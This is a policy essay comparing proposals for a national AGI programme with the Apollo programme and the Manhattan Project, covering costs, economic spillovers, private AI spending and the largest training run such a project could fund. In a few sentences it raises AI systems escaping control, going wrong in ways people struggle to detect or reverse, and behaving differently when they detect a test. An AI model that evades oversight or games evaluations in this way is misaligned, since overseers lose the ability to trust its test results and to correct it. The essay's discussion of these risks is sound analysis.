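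The White House would first set up a six-month steering committee of well-known scientists and technologists, reporting directly to the president. The model was the National Defense Research Committee, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1940, well before the United States entered the Second World War. Its members helped start the work that led to radar and the atomic bomb. A small team in the vice president's office would focus on longer-term competition in related fields such as energy and computing.

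The money would come partly from new federal funds, which would pay for the moonshots and for AI in civilian agencies. A national infrastructure bank would support data centres and other large projects with cheap loans, loan guarantees and investments. Guarantees can make public money go further. If the bank guaranteed $20 billion of private loans and expected to lose 5% of that, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $1 billion. But if demand for AI collapsed, many borrowers could default at once, and taxpayers would have to pay far more.

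The think tank also asked the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turned against the United States. For defence, it recommended export controls on code, hardware designs and training data, stricter security in universities and AI laboratories, and mandatory cybersecurity standards. On nationalisation, it told the government to clarify its own role and the private sector's, but did not recommend what those roles should be.

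Most of these measures address the risk that rivals will steal AGI or use it as a weapon. International cooperation on norms and standards might reduce other risks too. But the memo has no plan for what the general in charge of the Washington cluster should do if the system stopped following instructions.

### Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme

Chessen is a former diplomat who was working on AGI at RAND when the essay came out, and Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They agree with the commission that American leadership in AGI is vital, but think copying the Manhattan Project would be a strategic mistake. In their view, AGI should be trustworthy, reflect American values, benefit Americans broadly, and strengthen the economy and national security.

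Their programme has seven elements:

1. Spread AI through society, with public education, shared tools for each industry, and local offices that help small businesses adopt it. The offices would resemble the agricultural extension services that bring university research to farmers.
2. Develop civilian uses that people would notice, such as personalised teaching, better delivery of health care, more responsive government and stronger cyber defence.
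3. Fund research into other kinds of AI, because companies have concentrated on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If China succeeded with a different design, the United States would be less likely to be caught out.
4. Invest in safety and security, including ways to prevent serious accidents, test for national security threats and protect expensive models from theft.
5. Build a national supply of data that text alone cannot provide, such as data from robots and records of how experts solve difficult problems.
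6. Expand electricity production, particularly nuclear power, and use AI to run the grid more efficiently.
7. Conduct careful diplomacy with China, presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project so as to avoid a militarised race.

Parts of the programme might bring AGI closer, especially the new research, data and electricity, while others would mainly help people use existing AI. For example, a local office could help a bakery forecast its sales with a 2025 chatbot, which would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built AGI. This makes the programme a safer investment than the commission's, but also makes it harder to tell when it has succeeded. Chessen and Martell do not set a goal as clear as Apollo's, which was to land people on the Moon and bring them back.

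### Secrecy and the "wonder weapon"

Chessen and Martell object to a Manhattan-style programme mainly because it would make the public suspicious. People adopt a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are greater. Secret military development would make AGI harder to understand and concentrate power in a few hands. The public might then demand heavy regulation or refuse to use AGI, and the country would get little benefit from having built it.

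Their evidence is nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation. The example is useful but doesn't prove much by itself, because reactors also ran far over budget and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened people for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Governments had promoted civilian nuclear power openly since the 1950s, so openness evidently doesn't guarantee trust.

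Openness also conflicts with part of their plan. If a model is valuable enough to steal, its developers must keep some things secret, including the model's weights and probably the details of any dangerous abilities. A public programme could still publish its budget, goals and safety record. Chessen and Martell do not specify what it should keep secret, and that decision would largely determine how much it differed from the Manhattan Project in practice.

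They also reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology that, unlike an atomic bomb, is valuable only where organisations such as hospitals and factories put it to work. Hyperdimensional makes a similar point by asking how sensible a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been. Chessen and Martell draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how well it spreads new technology through its economy. If he is right, a country that got AGI six months late but used it better could still end up more powerful.

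This argument is persuasive for most uses of AGI, but one use of a general-purpose technology can matter more than the rest. AI that speeds up AI research could extend a country's lead while everyone else was still learning to use the previous version. METR's findings at Anthropic make that more plausible than it was when the essay appeared. Cyberattacks do not depend on wide adoption either. Chessen and Martell accept that the United States has to lead in defence uses of AGI, and say only that this is not enough. A supporter of the commission could agree with them about diffusion and still want the United States to get AGI first.

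### What "Apollo" means

| | The commission's programme | Parallel moonshots | Apollo-style programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Acquire AGI systems for national security | Develop trustworthy AGI and spread AI through society |
| Openness | Not specified | Limited, with strict controls on code and data | Public, with protection for valuable models |
| Leadership | Left to the executive branch | A general and the president's AI adviser for the main cluster | Civilian, with no agency named |
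| Money | Multiyear contracts, no total | Federal funds and an infrastructure bank, no total | Large federal investment, no total |
| Safety | Not mentioned in the recommendation | Mostly protection against rivals and theft | Research, testing and accident prevention |

Kuiken invoked Apollo because he admired how the government had hired companies to reach a difficult goal, and he saw a similar programme as a way to build AGI. Chessen and Martell also invoked Apollo, but they were more interested in what the space programme had done for the rest of society, including its scholarships, one of which paid for Martell's mother to study mathematics. Their programme is meant partly to build AGI, but more to spread its use. Its first two elements have more in common with China's AI Plus policy than with the commission's recommendation.

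A member of Congress asked to vote for "an Apollo programme for AI" should therefore find out whether the money is for building AI or for spreading its use. A building programme would spend mostly on chips, electricity and researchers, and its managers would judge it by what the resulting system could do. A programme to spread AI would spend mostly on training and advice, and would be judged by how much schools and businesses gained. Congress could fund both, but it would be wise to give them separate budgets, because a single delayed data centre could easily use up the money meant for local training and advice.

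## What was the Apollo programme, and what did it achieve?

Apollo was the American programme that first landed people on the Moon, in July 1969. Five more crews landed before it ended in December 1972. NASA, the US civilian space agency, ran the programme, and private companies built most of the equipment under contract. Kuiken admires Apollo for its use of contracts, while Chessen and Martell admire what it did for the rest of society. The historical record supports Kuiken better, because NASA reached a very hard goal on time, but economists disagree about how much the wider economy gained, and the public was less enthusiastic than people now remember.

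### The decision of 1961

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Congress created NASA the following year. In April 1961 the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Days later, an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy asked that month for a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

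NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a crewed landing since 1959. The Soviet head start counted for less because a landing needed a much bigger rocket than either country had. On 25 May, when Americans had spent a total of about 15 minutes in space, Kennedy asked the country to commit itself to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out".

Popular demand had little to do with the decision to start the Apollo programme. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, attributes the decision to "hard-edged political reasons", mostly the Cold War crises of the early 1960s. Spaceflight let the United States and the Soviet Union compete without fighting.

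### How NASA ran the work

NASA kept a fairly small staff and bought most of what it needed. In 1965 it had 34,300 employees and 376,700 contractor workers, a ratio of about one to eleven (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). Those figures cover all of NASA's work, of which Apollo was the largest part. The agency's first head, Keith Glennan, disliked adding to the government payroll and hoped that contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry.

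Thousands of firms took part, mostly as subcontractors, but ten companies received nearly 70% of the contract money in 1965. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation built the command module that carried the crew, and Grumman built the lunar module that landed on the Moon. When members of Congress complained that a few states got most of the money, NASA replied that it chose firms for their competence.

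NASA also kept the job of making the parts work together, which engineers call systems engineering. If Grumman's lander came out too heavy, Boeing's rocket might not lift it, and neither firm could settle that alone. The largest decision of this kind came in 1962, when NASA chose to leave the main craft in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander. This saved enough weight for a single Saturn V to carry everything. After the landing, though, the two craft had to find each other and dock in lunar orbit, where nobody could rescue the crew, so astronauts first practised docking near Earth in the Gemini programme. Although Apollo was a civilian programme, it borrowed freely from military management. NASA brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, to manage the schedule.

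The tests became more ambitious in steps:

- **November 1967:** Apollo 4, the first flight of the Saturn V, without a crew.
- **January 1968:** Apollo 5, an uncrewed test of the lunar module in Earth orbit.
- **April 1968:** Apollo 6, a second uncrewed Saturn V flight, with severe vibration and two engine failures.
- **October 1968:** Apollo 7, the first flight with a crew, in Earth orbit.
- **December 1968:** Apollo 8, the first crew to orbit the Moon.
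- **March 1969:** Apollo 9, a crewed test of the lunar module in Earth orbit.
- **May 1969:** Apollo 10, a rehearsal of everything except the landing itself.
- **July 1969:** Apollo 11, the landing.

These steps were bolder than they look in the list. To save time, NASA flew all three stages of the Saturn V together on its first launch instead of adding them one by one. After the trouble on Apollo 6, it sent a crew to the Moon on the next Saturn V. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches.

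### The fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure, so materials that would normally smoulder burned fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

NASA investigated the Apollo 1 fire itself, while Congress held hearings and later set up an outside safety panel. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. George Low, who took over the spacecraft office, ran a board that had to approve every design change.

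No crew flew for more than 20 months. NASA could accept the delay because work on the rocket continued and the original schedule had left some room before 1970. The accident killed the crew, and more than two dozen pad workers who tried to rescue them needed treatment for smoke inhalation. But nobody outside the spacecraft died, and the engineers could take the wreck apart to learn what had gone wrong.

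### What Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost

Estimates of Apollo's cost vary because people disagree about what to include. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) describes a NASA meeting that was meant to produce an agreed figure, but whose notes instead called the data "extremely sketchy". His own total, on the Planetary Society's website, is $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The conversion uses an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than general prices. Including Gemini and the robotic Moon probes raises the total to $28 billion before adjusting for inflation.

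NASA put the cost of Apollo at only $19.4 billion, close to Dreier's figure of $20.6 billion for direct project costs, which excludes facilities, salaries and overheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* uses NASA's figure to compare Apollo with the Manhattan Project.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
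| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Manager | Army Corps of Engineers | NASA |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A crewed Moon landing and safe return |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966 for Apollo and its other programmes combined. Chessen and Martell write that each project cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, but the Congressional Research Service gives that share only for the peak year, and average spending was lower.

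The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The Army set up a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Because nobody was sure which production method would work, it made two bomb fuels: enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The Army tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1946.

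The Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times an early estimate, although that estimate covered costs only to 1944. Few people could object to the spending. General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, wrote that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the bomb. Apollo's managers, by contrast, had to defend their budget in public every year.

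### Did the economy gain?

It is hard to measure what Apollo did for the economy, because NASA hired firms that were already good at aerospace. They might have grown anyway. The published version of the study by Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, gets around this problem in three steps:

1. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what spaceflight required. NASA's own choices would have been a poor guide, since they partly reflected what American firms already did well.
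2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for similar technologies, which showed which industries in which counties had a head start.
3. They compared how those industries grew after the space race began with the growth of similar industries elsewhere and of other industries in the same places.

Suppose electronics factories grew by 60% in a county with a head start and by 20% in a county without one. The 40-point gap might only mean that the first county's whole economy was growing faster. If its other industries also grew 5 points faster than the second county's, the method would subtract those 5 points and attribute the remaining 35 to the space race.

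Kantor and Whalley's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that employment, capital and output in the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50%. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms grew without becoming more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, when new technology would have had time to spread.

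Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put the figure at $1.60, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the method. Both versions found little sign of wider technological benefits.

Other economists give a more favourable answer. In *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity*, Corrado, Grassi and colleagues (2023) modelled the whole US economy, with space production able to generate technologies that other industries later adopt. They fitted the model to data from 1960 to 2018 and allowed for the possibility that space work had held technology back. They estimated that a 1% rise in space production increased the flow of new technologies by about 0.3%, and that adoption took a little over five years on average.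 In *Space exploration and economic growth*, Corrado, Cropper and Rao (2023) report that space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised GDP by an average of 2.2% after 20 years, compared with about 0.9% for activity since the 1980s.

In *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025) added data on 7.5 million patents and the citations between them. They estimate that a dollar spent on space in the 1960s eventually produced $2.20 of output, or $6 if gains in the distant future count as much as immediate ones.

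The findings differ partly because the methods can detect different effects. If space research improved computer chips and every factory in the country benefited equally, a comparison between counties would miss it. Kantor and Whalley also left out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, and any benefits outside manufacturing. A national model can capture such effects, but its estimate may also include growth from other causes in the same years, such as the spread of computers or universities. The patent data have a further problem, because they cover the whole aerospace industry, including aircraft. Aerospace patents peaked relative to other patents in the spring of 1960, a year before Kennedy's speech, so Apollo cannot have caused the peak.

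The county comparison better separates cause from coincidence, and it gives advocates of a new moonshot little reason to count on large spillovers. Government research in general has a stronger record. The economists Fieldhouse and Mertens credit non-defence government research with 20% to 25% of American productivity growth since the Second World War, according to Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth*. Kantor attributes the difference to Apollo mostly speeding up development of existing ideas, whereas basic research produces new ones.

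Whalley concludes that a mission should be worth its cost for its own sake. By that test, the case for Apollo depends on how much it was worth to put people on the Moon and beat the Soviet Union. The case for a national AGI programme depends on what the country would gain from having AGI, or from having it under public control, without counting heavily on inventions made along the way.

### Public support and the end of the money

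Apollo was never as popular as its reputation suggests. Launius found that throughout the 1960s most Americans told pollsters it was not worth the cost, except in one poll at the time of the first landing, when 53% said it was. Between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, 40% wanted cuts and 14% wanted more.

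The wording of a question about spending can change the answers considerably, and one poll in October 1965 did find a majority in favour of sending people to the Moon. But polls generally showed public opposition. According to The New Atlantis, a Harris poll in April 1970 found most people opposed even after two successful landings. Scientific American notes that Apollo became more popular later, when the public was no longer paying for it.

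These polls weaken one part of Chessen and Martell's argument. Apollo was public and civilian, and its astronauts were national heroes, yet this openness did not persuade most taxpayers that the programme was worth its price. Openness may still have prevented the suspicion that a secret programme would have caused. Apollo also needed much less from the public than AGI would, since it did not require people to let a new technology teach their children or read their medical records.

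Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. Some decline was natural, because designing and testing a rocket costs more than flying it again, but the cuts went further. NASA had planned ten missions to the lunar surface and flew seven, one of which turned back, according to the Cato Institute. NASA's spending fell by more than half in real terms between 1965 and the mid-1970s. In its budget request for 1974, NASA said that Apollo had met its objectives and that further funding was "not required".

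### The conditions for success

Later governments have often tried to repeat Apollo. The New Atlantis' *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (2016) argues that American space policy kept following the same model, with Mars as the target and a much longer timetable, and had little to show for hundreds of billions of dollars. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the federal government spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo (both in 2008 dollars). Unlike Apollo, this research had several goals, since officials wanted energy to be cheap, clean and secure, and it depended on private customers choosing to buy the results.

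Congress could recreate some of Apollo's advantages with a large enough budget and a capable agency. Others came from the nature of the task. An AGI programme can be tested against eight of them:

1. Everyone could tell whether NASA had succeeded. An AGI programme would need a goal that its critics would also recognise as met.
2. The basic science was known. The engineers had to invent a great deal of hardware, but they did not need a new theory of gravity. Researchers would have to know roughly how to build AGI, so that money and engineering could do most of the rest.
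3. The politicians who controlled the budget feared a rival. The fear would have to last for the whole programme, and winning would have to reduce the danger.
4. The money came early. The Planetary Society thinks that this helped NASA solve hard problems in time to meet the deadline. An AGI programme would need several years of funding that could survive an election.
5. The government was the only customer, and no company was going to the Moon by itself. A public AGI programme would need to do something that private developers would not do anyway.
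6. NASA employed enough good engineers to check its contractors' work and overrule them. An AGI agency would have to hire people of similar ability away from the frontier developers.
7. NASA could test in stages, and stop for more than a year when something went badly wrong. Failures in an AGI programme would have to be visible, limited in their harm and possible to learn from.
8. The public only had to tolerate Apollo. If an AGI programme depended on people using the result at work, at school or in hospital, it would need their active trust.

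## Does the Apollo comparison hold, and what would the money buy?

A national AGI programme would lack most of the conditions that helped Apollo succeed. The biggest difference is that NASA paid for nearly all the American work on reaching the Moon, whereas five American companies may spend $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Public money could still be useful, but building a larger version of what those companies are building is probably not the best use of it.

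### The goal and the science

Kennedy's goal fitted in a sentence, and anyone who followed Apollo 11 could tell that NASA had met it. "Build AGI" is a much worse goal because officials define AGI in different ways. Anthropic's systems arguably meet one of their definitions and almost certainly fail another, so a programme manager could declare success today or never, depending on which definition applied. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable expected the important abilities to arrive unevenly and piecemeal. If they are right, there may be no single day when a president could announce AGI.

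Congress could partly fix this by setting a narrower goal, such as a system that can finish a six-month research project without help. Outside referees would choose the topics after the developers had stopped training the system, because developers can train a model to pass almost any test they have already seen. This goal would be nearly as clear as a Moon landing, though critics could fairly say that such a system wasn't AGI.

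It is harder to say whether the science is known. AI researchers train large models on a great deal of data and then reward them for correct answers, and this method has worked well enough for AI to speed up AI research. If the same method can produce AGI, money and engineering could accomplish most of what remains, as they did for Apollo. Chessen and Martell are evidently unsure that it can, since they want public money for other designs.

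Kennedy also asked for the astronaut's safe return. The nearest equivalent for AGI is keeping it under control, and the science of control is much weaker. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that existing safety methods had significant limitations. A programme that copied Kennedy's wording could plan to build AGI, but it would need a scientific advance to be confident of controlling it.

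NASA could learn from its failures because they were obvious, but AI failures may be harder to notice. The roundtable's participants warned that a system pursuing a goal for a long time with little supervision might go wrong through a pattern of behaviour that people struggle to detect, interrupt or reverse. An AGI programme could still test in stages, giving a system more freedom only after it had behaved well with less. But passing these tests would be less reassuring than a successful test flight, since a capable system might behave differently when it detected a test.

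### Customers, investors and an end point

Boeing could sell its Saturn V stage only to NASA, whereas Nvidia and the frontier developers have many customers besides the government. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. A government agency would have to compete with companies like Amazon for chips, engineers and electricity, but it would be the only customer for a few things, such as a model trained on classified intelligence.

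Apollo was easy to justify because no private investor was going to pay for a moon landing. Washington had dominated research even more during the Second World War. SCSP's *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), a newsletter issue from the think tank that proposed parallel moonshots, reports that Vannevar Bush's wartime science office spent more than $536 million through some 2,500 contracts, at least ten times what the federal government had ever spent on science before. By October 1941, 78% of the country's leading physicists were involved in the office's work. Today's leading AI researchers, by contrast, often earn "well into the seven figures", according to the Mercatus Center, a policy research centre, and their employers own most of the equipment they need. SCSP concludes that the postwar arrangement, in which government funded research, universities made discoveries and industry applied them,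 is gone.

Apollo could also end once the last crew came home, because NASA could let the factories close without losing what it had achieved. A government that built AGI would have to keep running it, protecting it from thieves and improving it for as long as rivals improved theirs. It would also have to replace worn-out equipment. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, so a government with $300 billion of similar hardware would need to spend about $50 billion a year on replacements. The Manhattan Project is the better comparison here, since the Atomic Energy Commission took over its work after the war and kept making bombs.

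### Critics and defenders of the comparison

Most published criticism concerns the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Panellists at the 2025 roundtable said that secrecy, central control and overwhelming government dominance had made the bomb project possible, and that AI research had none of these features. They thought a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might do harm.

"Infeasible" seems too strong. A DX rating would put the government's chip orders ahead of other customers', and AI research is less open than the panellists suggested, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. The worry about harm is easier to defend. To take control, the government would have to break up or merge teams that are already making fast progress, and some of their best people might leave.

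Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to nuclear analogies more generally. She notes that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have become dominant. She grants it one merit: it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a bomb does its damage directly, while a released model does most of its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with such threats.

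Her point about release also matters for the Apollo comparison. NASA never had to let the public use a Saturn V, but an Apollo-style AGI programme would want teachers, doctors and small firms to use what it built. It would therefore have to deal with misuse on a scale NASA never faced.

Chessen and Martell could accept nearly all of this. They chose Apollo because it was open, civilian and meant to benefit society, and the engineering differences matter little to a programme that teaches people to use AI or pays for safety research. They also see the choice between the two models as more than branding, because they expect it to affect how AGI develops and who benefits.

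Their reply is fair, but if the comparison covers only openness and public purpose, they cannot use the Moon landing as evidence that an AGI programme would reach its technical goals on time. They would have to defend each part of the programme separately, which is probably what Congress should ask of them anyway.

### Apollo's share of today's economy

Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of US output in their most expensive year, which would now be about $132 billion. This is based on current output of about $33 trillion a year. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* gives an annual rate of about $32.5 trillion for the second quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows output growing at an annual rate of 6.2% in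 the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation.

Some estimates use 0.8% for the space programme instead. The difference comes from counting all of NASA's spending, of which Apollo was roughly half.

| | Amount | Share of $33 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share offering, November 2026 | $81 billion | 0.25% |
| Apollo or the Manhattan Project in its peak year, at today's output | $132 billion | 0.4% |
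| All of NASA in its peak year, at today's output | $264 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital spending by five companies in 2026, upper estimate | $828 billion | 2.5% |

The five companies are Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. At $828 billion a year, they would spend the equivalent of Apollo's peak share in about 58 days. Their 2026 spending would be more than two and a half times Dreier's inflation-adjusted estimate for the whole of Apollo. Investors also bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in its November offering, according to the Associated Press. That would cover more than seven months of a programme at Apollo's peak share.

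These comparisons somewhat overstate the companies' spending. The $828 billion figure is based on the top of each company's range, includes spending abroad and covers much besides AI. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to parts of the business other than its cloud division, and SpaceX also builds rockets. Most of the data centres will serve paying customers rather than train new models. But even if only a quarter of the money went to advanced AI, that would be more than $200 billion, well above Apollo's peak share.

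Private investment could also fall sharply. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. Fitzgerald still expects Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to spend about a trillion dollars between them in 2027. If investors cut their funding, a government could buy computing power for much less than it can now, which is a reason not to commit the whole budget at today's prices.

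### The largest training run a national project could fund

In July 2025 two researchers at Epoch AI estimated how far a national project could push the training of a single model. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI chips and spend about as much of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo had. They measured training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Their estimate has five steps:

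1. Spend $244 billion a year for three years. This was 0.8% of American output at the time, and 80% of it would buy hardware.
2. Buy chips that perform about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar, as Nvidia's H100 did. Assume that the chips bought in each later year do 30% more per dollar.
3. Use all of them on one model for 100 days. Count 40% of their theoretical speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, then double the result because training can use less precise arithmetic.
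4. Check the answer against the number of AI chips the country would have anyway. On the trend in Nvidia's sales, this would equal about 27 million H100s.
5. Check that there would be enough electricity. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

The first three steps give

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (244 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

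where 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days. The fourth step gives about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the training of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

Most of the gain would come from pooling chips. The $244 billion a year was close to what American companies were likely to spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway, so the government would mainly be directing chips the country would have owned without the programme. Berg and Ho thought pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

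### What has overtaken the estimate

Together, companies now spend more than the national project would have, but their known training runs are still far smaller than the one it proposed. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, nearly as much as Berg and Ho's project would have spent in a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The project's run would be 400 times larger. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold each year, as they have since 2020, they would reach that size in nearly four years.

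Developers may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, so the true gap could be smaller. But they also seem to have found better uses for their chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes companies using a lot of compute to test which training methods work before a long training run. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

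The most expensive known training run used hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. These estimates include only the share of the hardware's cost that matches the part of its life used by the run. Calculated the same way, and assuming the hardware lasts six years, Berg and Ho's 100-day run would cost about $27 billion. A large technology company could afford that, but none is known to have tried. This suggests that the people who know most about training models do not yet expect one enormous run to be worth the money. The people running a national programme might disagree and be right, but they would need a scientific reason.

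Pooling the country's chips would also be difficult, because merging the AI laboratories would not bring in all of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The government would have to take the remaining chips from cloud companies, whose customers, perhaps including banks and hospitals, use them for other work.

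The programme would also miss the estimated date of the end of 2027. If Congress funded a three-year programme at Apollo's share from the start of 2027, it would spend $132 billion a year. If chips had kept improving at the rate Berg and Ho assumed, their formula would give about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2029, which is about half their estimate and two years later. The earlier trend would have brought runs of this size at around the same time without a national programme.

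Even that assumes the government could buy the chips without driving up their price, a problem Berg and Ho acknowledged leaving out. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so some buyers already have more money than they can use. New capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But in the short run, a government that spent another $132 billion would get many of its chips by leaving other buyers with fewer.

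### What public money could add

Companies usually pay for work if they can sell the result. Public money adds most where the benefits go largely to people outside the company doing the work, or where only the government can do the job.

Security is partly that kind of work. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the developer may lose sales, but the country may lose a military advantage. The developer therefore has too little reason to guard against the most capable thieves. But the government could make rich companies pay for their own guards and locked rooms. Taxpayers' money would do more good if spent on things companies can't easily buy, such as intelligence about foreign spies, mock attacks by government hackers, and secure sites where university researchers could study dangerous models.

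Safety research has a stronger claim to public funding. A method for controlling AI does the most good when every developer uses it, so the company that discovers it gains little advantage over its competitors. A tenth of Apollo's share, about $13 billion a year, would be roughly 165 times the implied budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. There may not be enough trained researchers to spend that much well, so the budget would have to grow over several years.

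Research on neglected AI methods needs long-term funding more than huge sums. Most of these methods will fail, and investors have little reason to wait ten years to find out. In 1945 Bush asked for "stability of funds over a period of years", with scientists in control of their own work, and the same terms would suit this research. But a new design that reached AGI might make existing safety methods useless, so its funders would also have to fund research on controlling it.

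On energy, the government's authority may matter more than its budget. Berg and Ho estimate that enough gas generation for their project would cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips. Time is the bigger problem, because power plants of more than three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Companies can pay for turbines, but they need the government's help with permits and new transmission lines. Chessen and Martell note that China is expanding its annual power generation five times as fast as the United States, so a race to build the largest data centres would favour China in that respect.

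The government also holds data that no company can buy, including health records and the results of publicly funded experiments. The Genesis Mission is already preparing some of the scientific data. Chessen and Martell want a national system because companies would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. They are probably right that this would be inconvenient. But patients did not share their medical records to help build AGI, so a national system would need strict limits on who could use the records and for what.

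Public bodies also need access to computing. At the price Berg and Ho used, $5 billion would buy about 110,000 H100 chips. Universities could use them to check companies' claims, and testing agencies could examine models without borrowing a developer's equipment, though the chips would not put the government at the frontier. Renting would be cheaper in normal times, but a public cluster would be more useful in an emergency, when everyone wanted the same chips or the company renting them out was under investigation.

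The government could do all this without training AGI itself. Doing so would give it control over what the system was for, who could use it and when to stop. Companies are already moving fast, so anyone who wants taxpayers to fund a giant training run should explain why the government would use that control better than companies would.

### Is inventing AGI first worth so much?

If Jeffrey Ding is right that national power depends mainly on the diffusion of technology, a programme aimed at invention may have the wrong goal. His evidence comes from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which took decades to spread. According to the publisher O'Reilly's summary of his account, the United States kept its lead over Japan through faster diffusion. Ding attributes much of the difference between countries to "skill infrastructure", the education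 and training that produce people able to apply a technology.

Public money spent on getting AGI a year earlier could buy very little if another country adopts it faster. Suppose a hypothetical country, Alphaland, gets AGI first and each year starts using it well in another 4% of its economy. Betaland gets AGI a year later but adds 8% a year. Two years after Alphaland gets AGI, both countries are using it in 8% of their economies. After five years, Betaland is using it in 32% and Alphaland in 20%.

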